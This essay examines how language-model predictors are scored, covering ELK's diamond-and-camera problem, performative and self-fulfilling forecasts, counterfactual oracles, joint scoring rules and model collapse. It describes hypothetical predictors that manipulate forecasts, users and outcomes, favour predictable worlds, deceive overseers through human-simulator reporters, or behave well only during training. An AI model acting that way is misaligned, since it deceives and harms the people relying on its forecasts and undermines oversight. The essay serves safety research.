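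*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) is about how little anybody established about the assistant character. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) says that developers tell the assistant what work to do, but they give it no life story, it remembers nothing from one chat to the next, and nobody has settled what kind of thing it is. One reader of *the void* compares this to writing half of a dialogue as a "xyzzy", an alien. You get notes on its planet's climate, how its species evolved and what xyzzys commonly say. If the other writer asks about its favorite video game, which the notes don't cover, you make something up and try to stay consistent with it afterwards. Many answers would fit the notes, but none of them is the one a real xyzzy would have given.

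The model's improvisations presumably draw on what its training text says about AI. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* cites a finding that questions to Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activate internal features associated with robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment. A contributor to *Jan's shortform*, an online discussion thread, points to related work in which some of a model's internal features responded both to abstract descriptions of biases in a reward model (a network that grades replies) and to the formatting that marks a chat with an assistant. The contributor concludes that models represent the assistant character, and that indirect evidence about such characters shapes the representation. The forecast can therefore be about this character, though the character is the model's guess from an incomplete description.

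Describing the assistant as a next-token predictor, as people usually do, makes the problem worse. In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that developers shouldn't make the assistant think of itself this way, partly because the self-reference leaves the character underdetermined. Let $c(w)$ be the probability that the character says $w$, and let $q(w)$ be the probability the model assigns to $w$. The model predicts the character correctly when $q(w) = c(w)$. If all we know about the character is that it says whatever the model predicts, then $c(w) = q(w)$. These are the same equation, and every forecast satisfies it. The model is again scored on its own samples, this time because of the way people described the character, not because of the sampling procedure.

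One objection is that post-training fills the gap. In one common stage, people or other models write example replies, and a program scores the network on them token by token, as in pretraining. Later stages reward some replies and not others. One commenter on *the void* thinks this pressure far outweighs the influence of pretraining text about AI characters. In the commenter's simplified case, with only a "good" and a "bad" persona, discussion of misaligned AI in the corpus might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, while post-training shifts them by orders of magnitude more.

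Another commenter replies that many characters behave well throughout post-training, including some that would behave badly later. To use invented numbers, two bits of evidence multiply the odds by 4, and twenty bits multiply them by about a million. If post-training supplies twenty bits against a persona that misbehaves during training, the two bits from pretraining hardly matter. But post-training supplies no evidence against a persona that behaves perfectly during training and differently afterwards, so the two bits from pretraining are the only evidence. This reasoning holds if training works by weighing hypotheses, but a third commenter doubts that training is Bayesian enough for such arguments to be very convincing.

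Developers could also base the character on a real person. A reader of *the void* proposes training a model to be Abraham Lincoln, with a second model checking each output against everything Lincoln wrote. Lincoln was a real person with a coherent character, so the forecasts would be about something definite for a great many questions, though less so for a question about tax software. Nostalgebraist's blog bot, Frank, is an existing example, which began as a GPT-2 model trained further on the blog. Nostalgebraist doesn't regard Frank as a clean test, partly because the early versions used models that are very weak by today's standards.

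### From a token to a claim

We could score a predictor against events instead of text, counting a forecast as accurate if the world turns out as forecast. A language model forecasts tokens, which usually aren't true or false, so this meaning of accuracy is hard to apply to it, even though it seems the most natural one.

Suppose the prefix is "The council's vote on the stadium will", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to *pass*, 0.25 to *fail* and 0.15 to *be* as the next word. The 0.6 is the probability that the next word is *pass*, which is different from a 60% chance that the plan will be approved. *Pass* might lead to "pass unnoticed", and *be* might lead to "be a formality" or "be close". To find the probability that the text predicts approval, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that predict it, in whatever words.

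Even that total is the probability that a writer predicts approval. If nearly all local columnists expect the plan to be approved, the right forecast of their text might be 0.9 while the plan's chance of approval is 0.6. To score the model against the vote itself, we need four things that the text doesn't supply. The first is a proposition, such as "the council will approve the stadium plan", with a decision on whether an amended plan counts. The second is a rule for settling the outcome, such as checking the council's published minutes. The third is a date, since "will pass" with no deadline can never turn out false. The fourth is the model's probability for the proposition, which may differ from its probability of writing any particular word.

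Much of what a model writes makes no claim that can be checked against events. "Could you send me the file?" is a question, "Chop the onions finely" is an instruction, and nobody can check whether a detective in a new story lit his pipe. Even in sentences that do make claims, words such as "the" and "of" are only parts of a claim. A predictor's preference for accuracy about events would therefore apply to most of its tokens only through their effect on the claims around them.

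The model could also choose which claims to make. With a perfect forecast, a claim that has a 70% chance of being true has an average log loss of 0.611 nats, and a claim that is certain has zero loss. A model that minimizes total loss would do best to write that Tuesday follows Monday, or to write stories that make no claims. A model that minimizes excess loss, the loss above that of a perfect forecast, would do just as well with an accurate 70% forecast. Neither objective would favor the claims people need, unless a user's question fixes the proposition in advance.

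### The diamond and the camera

A resolution rule scores a forecast against some record of what happened, and the record can be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with a diamond in an automated vault. A model receives footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions by the security system, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. A search program then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. The predicted footage can look the same whether the actions keep the diamond safe or let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the lens.

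Suppose that under some plan the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.90, a thief takes it and fools the camera with probability 0.08, and a thief takes it in plain view with probability 0.02. The camera will then show a diamond with probability 0.98, so a model that forecasts 0.98 has no excess loss when scored against the footage. The same forecast has an excess loss of 0.084 nats when scored against whether the diamond is still in the vault, because the correct probability of that is 0.90. More training on footage would keep the model's forecast at 0.98.

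The same gap exists between a fact and a written report of it. A newspaper's statement that the diamond is safe is a reading from the data-collection process, and a pretrained model predicts readings. Hubinger and colleagues make a corresponding point about prompts. An operator can condition a model on an article that reports a safe diamond, but not directly on the diamond being safe. They suggest adding observations, such as reports from several reliable outlets on different days, until only the fact would explain them. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras for the vault are sensible but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find actions that fool all the cameras together.

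"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims to find out what the predictor has worked out internally. To predict footage from a camera that somebody is about to cover, a model must in some way represent the covering. The paper therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The table gives both reporters' answers in two cases.

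| Camera shows | In the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| diamond | no diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases include nothing like the bottom row, because a person who sees a convincing picture would label it wrongly, so the two reporters have the same training loss. If people mislabel a few training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Similarly, the rule that predicted the true capital of Australia had the higher loss when some of the files said *Sydney*.

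Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more varied answers, in the hope of favoring one that responds to the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could also pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state but still carry no information about whether the diamond is there. So a developer can't make a model predict facts just by adding an output that answers questions about them.

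### Training on questions with known answers

Some facts are recorded well enough that a developer can train the model on outcomes directly. The training data would be questions with a fixed proposition, resolution rule and date, each paired with what happened. The stadium question becomes "Will the council's minutes record approval of the plan by 30 June?" The model answers before seeing the outcome, and a program scores the answer afterwards.

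If the model must answer with the single token *yes* or *no*, its next-token probabilities are a forecast of the event, and log loss measures the error in that forecast. If the model instead writes a percentage, a program can score it by the squared difference between the percentage, read as a probability, and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the event has a 70% chance, a model that always writes "70" has an average loss of 0.21, while a model that writes "50" half the time and "90" half the time has an average loss of 0.25. The model does best by writing "70" with certainty, so only the written number is a forecast of the event, and the token probabilities are not.

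This kind of training has limits that text prediction doesn't have. If the model's pretraining text already includes news of the vote, the question tests memory rather than foresight, so developers need questions that resolved after that text was collected. A question about 2036 can't be scored until 2036. The score also still depends on a record, so if the minutes are wrong, the model does best by predicting the error. If the outcome is still open when the model answers, its answer might affect the outcome, which gives a predictor that values low loss a motive to influence it that questions about the past don't.

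A model could also keep what a text says apart from whether it is true. Suppose the diamond is safe with a probability of 0.9. The vault's owners announce that it is safe 95% of the time when it is, and 50% of the time when it isn't, because they would rather not admit a theft. The probability that they announce it is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

and the probability that the diamond is safe, given the announcement, is

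$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.905} \approx 0.945$$

A predictor of text needs only the 0.905 probability that the owners announce the diamond is safe. A model built to answer questions about the world would treat the announcement as evidence and the diamond's safety as a hidden variable, and report a 0.945 probability that the diamond is safe. This model can't confuse the owners' claim with the truth, because it represents them as separate quantities. But estimating the 50% chance that the owners would call a missing diamond safe takes cases in which somebody found out it was gone, and the hardest cases are those in which nobody finds out.

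### User messages and tool results

In deployment, the model writes only part of many documents. In a conversation, the user writes some of the tokens. If the model can use tools, software also inserts search results, program output or file contents into the prefix. A language model computes a forecast at every position it reads, including those in a user's message. The software normally discards these forecasts, but it could score them.

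Suppose the model generates a question about whether the user wants the red chair or the blue one, and assigns probabilities of 0.8 to *red* and 0.2 to *blue* as the first word of the answer. The user writes *blue*, so the loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$ nats. This loss measures prediction error as it did in pretraining, because the user could have written something else, the program didn't draw the word from the model's probabilities, and a model with more information about the user would have predicted the word better. The table shows how the loss's referent changes within one conversation.

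| Token in the conversation | Where it comes from | What its forecast can be scored against |
|---|---|---|
| a word in the model's question | the model's forecast | only the sample itself, unless we choose another referent |
| *blue* | the user | what the user wrote |
| "17", from a weather service | the service | what the service returned |

During generation, then, the tokens the model writes have no outside answer to be scored against, but a conversation can contain many tokens the model didn't write. A predictor that values low loss and counts only those other tokens would have a well-defined goal in deployment. Its own words would affect the loss only through the replies they bring about, so it could have a motive to steer the conversation towards replies that are easy to predict. Tool results are also only reports about the world. A forecast of the weather service's output is about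 the number the service returns, so if a broken thermometer in Paris reads 17 when the temperature is 12, the right forecast is 17.

These tokens come from outside the model only if something other than the model plays the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how developers train assistants on conversations with a language model that plays the user. In the most common version, the simulator writes every user message from an instruction and a goal, which requires no human data. A second version starts with a real first message from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and the simulator writes the rest. A third adds a personality, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. If the simulator is a separate network, the assistant's forecasts of its messages can still be wrong, but their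 accuracy measures how well the assistant predicts the simulator, not people. If the same network plays both parts with the same forecasts, the user's words are also its own samples, except for the human-written opening message in the WildChat version.

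## When the output changes what it is scored against

A user's reply comes from outside the model, but it can still depend on the model's output, because the user has usually read the model's question first. The output can also affect other future text and events before anyone computes the score. For example, people may act on a forecast, or a scraper may collect the model's text for the next corpus. The output can't change a file that was finished in 2019. So a predictor that values low loss and is scored against future text or events can lower its loss either by forecasting better or by making the outcome easier to forecast.

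### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose people follow a prefix with token A half the time, and in 2030 a model writes 60% of the pages that contain this prefix. If the model gives A a probability of $q$ and a program samples from that exact forecast, the share of pages with A will be

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6q \;=\; 0.2 + 0.6q$$

The same formula could describe a bank run that has a 20% chance if a trusted newspaper calls it impossible and an 80% chance if the newspaper calls it certain. Solving $q = 0.2 + 0.6q$ gives a single fixed point, 0.5, so 50% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. The table compares it with three forecasts that don't match and gives the losses in nats.

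| Forecast | Resulting chance | Entropy | Excess loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.627 | 0.040 | 0.667 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.610 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.539 | 0.189 | 0.729 |

If the forecast had no influence and the chance stayed at 0.5, announcing 0.8 would raise the average loss from 0.693 to 0.916 nats. Log loss therefore rewards honest forecasts of events that don't depend on the forecast. But here, announcing 0.8 raises the chance to 0.68. The forecast is 12 percentage points too high, which adds 0.040 nats to the average loss, but the event is now easier to predict than a coin flip, which lowers the loss by 0.066 nats.

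The best forecast is about 0.835, and 0.165 does equally well. The honest forecast has a higher loss than any other forecast near it. A predictor that optimizes for low loss would therefore have a reason to exaggerate but no reason to prefer one direction, and an accident of its training could determine whether it encourages the bank run or discourages it. Squared error makes the exaggeration worse, because the best forecast is then complete certainty, even though the event will fail to happen 20% of the time.

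A weaker influence has a smaller effect. If people write A 60% of the time and the model writes 30% of the pages, the honest forecast is 0.6. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.67, which makes A appear on 62% of the pages. The exception is when human writers are split exactly evenly, where the honest forecast still scores best until the model writes more than half of the pages. If the model writes none of the pages, its forecast has no influence, as in pretraining. If it writes all of them, every forecast is a fixed point, as when a model is scored on its own samples.

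Only a predictor that minimizes total loss and counts its own influence has this reason to exaggerate. One that minimizes excess loss would announce the stable forecast, 0.5. A predictor that treats the resulting chance as given and keeps correcting its forecast to match would also move towards 0.5, going from 0.8 to 0.68 to 0.608 and so on.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how large such errors might be by simulating events with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear influences. Over 948 cases, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. For yes-or-no events, they found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, but these rules are impractical because they penalize an error in one part of the probability range exponentially more than the same error elsewhere. They also proved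 that no proper scoring rule can achieve this with three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

### Share prices and predictable worlds

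Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that is trained on past share prices and news articles and then predicts a share's price a year ahead. Its users trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A predicted rise could come true in the same way. Several forecasts may therefore be accurate, and accuracy doesn't determine which one the model will give.

Minimizing loss sometimes narrows the choice among honest forecasts, meaning those that are accurate once announced. In a bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected log loss of an honest forecast equals its entropy, which is 0.325 nats at 10% and 90% but 0.673 at 60%. A predictor that minimized expected loss among honest forecasts would never announce 60%. The other two would tie, even though one probably saves the bank and the other probably ruins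 it.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same preference on a larger scale. A predictor that chose its forecasts for their effect on accuracy would favor stable, highly predictable worlds, which generally aren't good places to live. Because living people are harder to predict than dead ones, it could favor worlds in which people have died.

People might refuse to act on a forecast if they could see it led somewhere terrible, but Hubinger and colleagues answer that the predictor could then score better by searching for futures that look good to its readers, who are poor judges of the distant future. Even an obviously bad forecast can come true. For example, a shareholder who expects the price to fall does better by selling, although shareholders as a group would do better if nobody sold. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, are less worried about deceptive appearances,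 because a future only has to look good enough for people to go along with the forecast, and making it look better than that wouldn't improve the predictor's score.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a program hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure event. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards. If $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward for answer $o$ about quantity $F$ is

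$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change that value, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. This design is called a counterfactual oracle.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answers, but people usually do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its answers were hidden, but not when they were public. Training is also slow, because if the program hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a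 hundred.

The design fails if people can get the answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first could predict the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to do something similar by rephrasing the question and asking again. They also imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's, so it has to predict the effects of the other's forecast. The two answers are consistent only at a fixed point, which makes the forecasts self-fulfilling again. Predicting a world in which no oracle can exist would avoid this, but outcomes in that world can't be observed, so nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict them.

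*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. With a language model, an operator could try to get a similar effect through the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt in which people have committed to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator gives a certain result, and the generator has just given that result. They are pessimistic about this approach, partly because the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator than to the result occurring by chance.

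Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This could stop it from writing a persuasive message, but a one-word forecast can still be self-fulfilling.

### Asking only about the past

A forecast can't cause events that happened before it, so operators could limit their questions to the past. Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways of doing this. Operators could ask about the period between the latest training text and the model's construction, but that period is short. Or they could ask about an altered past, for example one in which nobody had developed AI. The model would then have to disregard what it learned about the real past, and training may have made that difficult.

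Either way, the model has to treat the period as over. If it treated the period as the present, it might still choose a forecast for the effects that forecast would have. The model's existence is also evidence about what happened afterwards, because somebody must have built it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might steer every history it predicts towards its own creation, possibly at too early a date. A model might also expect a similar model in the predicted period to make the same forecast, and so choose one that would come true for both. Operators would also give up forecasts of the future, which are what many of them want an oracle for.

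### Ignoring one's own influence

A consequence-blind predictor ignores its own influence, but it can still account for traders reading forecasts and acting on them. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it might replace its own forecast, wherever that appears in its model of the world, with a rough estimate of such forecasts. In the earlier example, if it estimates that the newspaper will announce 0.3, it predicts a chance of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.38$. When the newspaper publishes 0.38, the chance becomes 0.428. The forecast is wrong, but the predictor didn't select it to make the event easier to predict.

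They regard complete consequence-blindness as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. A completely blind predictor would have to ignore every way its forecast can influence the outcome, whether through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate the forecast, or through the questions people ask next. There is some reason for optimism about a weaker property, honest reporting of estimated probabilities. A predictor that reports honestly can stop once it has its estimates, whereas one that maximizes its expected score must also calculate what to report. On historical data this extra calculation never changes the answer, so training may well favor honest reporting because it is simpler.

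Bengio, Richardson and colleagues apply a similar idea to training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They call training consequence-invariant if it depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so that the effects of a deployed forecast never influence which predictor training selects. They also want the data to separate facts from claims, so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the people who make them. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers.

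A loss-valuing predictor is a hard case for this argument, because a single goal could coordinate all of its answers without increasing its loss on the training data. The dispute is over whether such predictors are rare. The safety argument also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse. Bengio and his co-authors specify what their data preparation must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

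### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each way people might respond to the forecast. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if many Covid cases are forecast, which keeps cases low, and does nothing if few are forecast, so cases rise. No single forecast can be correct, but a predictor can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it, because the government's response is the only way the forecast affects the outcome.

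The predictor can then lower its loss by influencing which response people choose. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a hospital picks whichever has the higher forecast. If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital picks the first treatment, and the predictor's average loss is 0.693 nats. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for the first, the hospital picks the second, where an accurate forecast has an average loss of 0.562 nats. Nobody tries the first treatment, so nobody discovers that its forecast was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this kind of misreporting in general.

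One proposed solution is to score an estimate of the excess loss. In the bank-run example, the honest forecast has zero excess loss and the forecast of 0.8 has 0.040, so the honest forecast scores better. But the proposed estimators need at least two outcomes for each response, so the method suits forecasts about many similar patients better than a forecast of one newspaper's front page. It also doesn't reward a predictor for choosing a good fixed point over a bad one.

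*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) makes two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If two predictors are both honest about the treatments, each scores zero whichever treatment the hospital picks, because an outcome that is easier to predict raises both accuracies equally.

Suppose one predictor again claims that the first treatment works for 20%, while the other honestly says 50%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the hospital acts on the most favorable forecast anyone has made, so it still picks the first treatment. The liar's average loss is 0.916, compared with 0.693 for the honest predictor, so its score is −0.223. Exaggerating the second treatment doesn't help either. If the liar claims that it works for 90%, the hospital picks it, and the liar again scores worse than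 the honest predictor.

The main theorem shows that, when no predictor can gain by changing its report, the hospital picks the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth. The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and it guarantees strict incentives for honesty only about the treatment the hospital picks. The conditions also have to be detailed enough, because if a forecast names a restaurant but not a dish, the predictor can still influence what the diner orders. Hudson proves that no symmetric scoring rule of another form gives the same incentives, so developers would probably have to build this competition deliberately.

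Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose actions based on the model's forecasts. The training calculation included how a forecast affected the user's choice, so ordinary training directly rewarded manipulation. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the user did better.

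In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition with an exact copy did about as well as removing the reward. The method can therefore work in a small simulation where the experimenter knows all the probabilities and writes the user's decision rule.

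### An incentive that pretraining never created

The main objection to all these worries is that pretraining never rewards a model for influencing what it predicts, because the text is fixed. A model has an incentive to influence outcomes only if it already has low loss as a goal, takes that loss to be measured against something its output can affect, and takes that effect into account. A model that only computes forecasts meets none of these conditions. It might predict that share prices will fall, and its readers might then make the prediction come true, but the model would not have chosen the forecast for that effect.

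This is a strong objection to the claim that pretraining makes models manipulate the world, but it's weaker when applied to every later use of a model. Hudson lists several ways influence could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a habit it learned on historical data might turn into manipulation once its forecasts can affect events. Developers might also use a training method that doesn't rely on gradients.

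Selection between models could also favor forecasts that influence outcomes, even if no model has a goal. Suppose a company tests two forecasting models on 10,000 separate events, each with a chance of $0.2 + 0.6q$, where $q$ is the model's forecast. The first model always forecasts 0.5, and the second always forecasts 0.8. The second model's expected loss is 0.026 nats lower per event, so over 10,000 events it will almost certainly have the better record. A company that selects on that record will then keep the second model, even though it forecasts 0.8 for events whose actual chance is 0.68.

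### Caring about one token or many

A predictor that minimizes only the loss on its current token would change its forecast only to make that token easier to predict. In the earlier example, the best dishonest forecast lowers the loss by just 0.028 nats. Such a small gain doesn't guarantee honesty, since the example involves a single forecast. A small reduction in loss can also come with a large effect on the world, because the loss doesn't measure how much people care about the event.

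A predictor that minimizes its total loss over many tokens could also make a worse forecast now to get easier ones later, much as it might steer its own text towards predictable passages. Suppose an event has a 50% chance whatever the predictor says. Announcing 0.8 raises its expected loss by 0.223 nats. If the false forecast leads a user to ask ten follow-up questions with an average loss of 0.3 nats instead of 0.5, the predictor's loss on those questions falls by 2 nats in total. A predictor that minimized only its loss on the first forecast would announce 0.5.

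How a predictor uses this freedom depends on how it adds up its results. Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor maximizing total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimizing total inaccuracy would have an incentive to make people stop asking. Hiding some answers doesn't remove these incentives. A counterfactual oracle that optimized its score on later questions could still distort its answers, because people read most of them and use them to decide what to ask next.

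A predictor's objective might also include how its old forecasts turn out. If such a predictor gave a merger a 90% chance last month, and an executive now asks it for advice, it could recommend whatever helps the merger go through. A predictor whose only objective is its expected accuracy at the time of the forecast has no incentive to do this. The two predictors have the same loss on historical text, where neither can act after forecasting.

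Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training on separate predictions produces a predictor that optimizes only one prediction at a time, but they know of no way to guarantee this. Even such a predictor could act as if it were optimizing many, if it treated its own choice as evidence of what its copies would choose. It might then give a slightly worse forecast that makes its copies' questions easier, expecting them to do the same for it. Rubi and Johannes hope that predictors will ignore such connections by default, but on finished text a predictor that took them into account would make the same forecasts as one that didn't.

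## Experiments that train models on text they wrote

Pretraining never scores a model on its own writing, but later training often does, and its designers must then choose what the score measures. They can treat the model's samples as correct and train the model to imitate them, reward the model for being confident in what it wrote, or take the score from an outside source, such as a stronger model, a human rater or an answer key. Researchers have tried all three, and their experiments show how each one changes a model's predictions.

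### Imitating its own samples

Training a model to imitate its own samples does not change its forecast on average, as calculated earlier. But any finite batch of samples differs a little from the forecast that produced it, and the model learns the difference. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. Ten rolls have a 16% chance of including no 2. If someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again, and neither can any die weighted to match its later rolls.

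The same thing happens to a forecast. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, and each new model copies the frequencies in 100 samples from the one before. Averaged over many such chains, the probability of A stays at 0.7. In any single chain, it drifts until it reaches 0 or 1 and then stays there, because later models can't relearn a token that has disappeared from the samples. In the long run, 70% of chains produce only A and 30% produce only B. Random sampling alone brings every chain to zero loss on its own samples.

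*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens with any number of outcomes if each model copies its sample exactly. It calls the whole process "model collapse", in which rare outcomes disappear first and most of the variety is lost later.

They also tested it on OPT-125M, a small Meta model. Further training on Wikipedia text lowered the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of that text, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation of the model. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points, or roughly half a nat per token. The damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation.

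This experiment isn't a clean test of drift, because the program generated text with beam search instead of sampling from the model's forecast. The search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the text was more predictable than ordinary samples. Training on such text pulls a model towards its own most probable text, even on average. Later generations did write more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced.

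Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute what such results show. They point out that in an earlier write-up of the OPT experiments, perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. That counts as collapse under some definitions but not others, and they found eight definitions in 28 papers. They also argue that the usual setup is unrealistic because it deletes all the earlier data at each generation.

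### What keeps the drift small

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training as a random walk in which each generation's sampling error is one step. Its simplest model estimates the average of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The first estimate comes from 100 real data points, and each later one from data generated with the previous estimate. The table gives the variance of the error. The last row applies the same calculation to a program that never deletes anything.

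| Data for each new estimate | Variance after 10 estimates | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points from the latest estimate | 0.100 | grows without limit |
| points from the latest estimate, doubling in number each time | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| all earlier data plus 100 new points | 0.015 | 0.016 |

In the last row, the new points make up only $1/i$ of the data at step $i$, so they add a variance of only $0.01/i^2$, and these amounts add up to a finite total. The original data carry enough weight that later errors can't move the estimate far, but nothing pulls it back towards the true average. Adding fresh human text at every generation does pull it back. For example, if people use A half the time, the model gives A a probability of 0.7, and a tenth of each new training set is human text, the next model's forecast will average 0.68.

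Xu and colleagues also show that variety can vanish when each generation estimates the variance of the data instead of the mean. The estimate is right on average at every step, yet it almost certainly shrinks to zero. A number that is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, depending on a coin flip, behaves similarly. Its expected value never changes, but one flip of each kind leaves it at 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs grow very large and keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

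Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing a language model's training data with adding to it. They pretrained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new collection of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. A growing collection that contained only the latest model's stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so size alone didn't explain the difference. For image models, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated.

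GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment also came from language models. The stories could still serve as a fixed reference for the chain of models because no model in the chain wrote or changed them. A model's predictions can refer to text that people didn't write, as long as the model's own errors don't change that text.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), however, concludes that avoiding collapse requires considerably less generated data than original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error can stay bounded and still not fall when developers add more data.

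In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They studied only one generation, so their results can't show whether errors accumulate. The synthetic text came from a separate model, Mistral 7B. Training on its rewrites of web pages did not clearly harm the models, and a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbooks that Mistral composed from web-derived keywords and outlines gave a notably higher loss. One plausible reason is that a rewrite keeps most of what the human author wrote, while a newly composed textbook contains mostly text to which Mistral already assigned a high probability.

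Outside text used in training can also slow drift after the weights are fixed. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly fed models their own output without updating the weights and found that the text drifted more slowly when it began with a passage from the training data.

### Sampling errors that repeat

The zero average depends on fresh random draws. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common setting in vLLM, a program for running language models, violates this condition. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. The numbers follow a distribution that makes each token's chance of being picked equal to the probability the model gave it. A seed determines the sequence of draws, so setting one seed for a batch gives every reply in it the same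 draws.

If a token has probability $p$ and its draw is $x$, it appears in a share $e^{-x(1-p)/p}$ of replies, averaged over the other tokens' draws. With $p = 0.3$ and a lucky draw of 0.2, the token appears in 63% of replies. Suppose training raises its probability to match that share. If the next generation gets the same draw, the token appears in 89% of replies, and a generation later in 98%. Reusing the draw keeps pushing the share in the same direction, whereas with a new draw each time the expected share stays at 30%.

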